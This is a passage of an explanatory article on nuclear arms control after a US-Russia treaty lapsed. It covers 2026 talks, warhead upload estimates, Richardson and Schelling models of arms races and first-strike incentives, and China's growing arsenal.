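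The talks then made no progress for months. At the half-year mark, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington had declined a dialogue. In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (AP, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026), but they set no limits.

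Both countries can add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 more, some of them only after several years | about 400 more |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | up to 800, hundreds of them within days or weeks | hundreds |

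If both did everything possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, which the Federation considers highly unlikely.

Lavrov's promise resembles the fish farmers' vow to stop filtering as soon as anyone else did. A mistaken belief that the other side has cheated is enough to end this kind of restraint, and neither side now has inspectors on the other's bases. Some evidence suggests that small doubts do not end it at once. The US government judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but the Biden administration's nuclear strategy of that year did not order an increase.

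Richardson's model helps explain why inspections matter. The Federation expects planners without data to prepare for the worst case. Suppose two countries have a reaction strength of 0.95 and would settle at 200. If each assumes that its rival has 10% more than it really has, the effective reaction strength rises to 1.045 and there is no equilibrium. At 0.9, the same overestimate would raise the equilibrium from 100 to 1,000. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the reaction strengths, so we cannot use the model to predict whether a race will follow the treaty's expiry. The model also leaves out budgets and factories, which limit any real arsenal.

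Schelling's argument points to a different danger, that adding warheads can raise the gain from striking first even if the other side matches the increase exactly. About half of America's 400 land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one. This would make them better targets, because an attacker might destroy all three warheads on a missile with one or two of his own. Adding warheads to submarines would raise the gain from striking first much less, but a limit on total warheads alone does not distinguish between the two kinds of increase.

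China's growing arsenal complicates a new treaty. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts that arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China says those two should make cuts first, while American officials want any new agreement to deal with China's growth. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair of them would be stable alone. Suppose three countries each have a burden of 1 and react with strength 0.6 to each of the others. Any two of them alone would settle at 25, but with all three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which is greater than its burden, so they never settle. A treaty between the United States and Russia would limit only two of the three arsenals, and it would last only as long as both were willing not to respond to China's growth.
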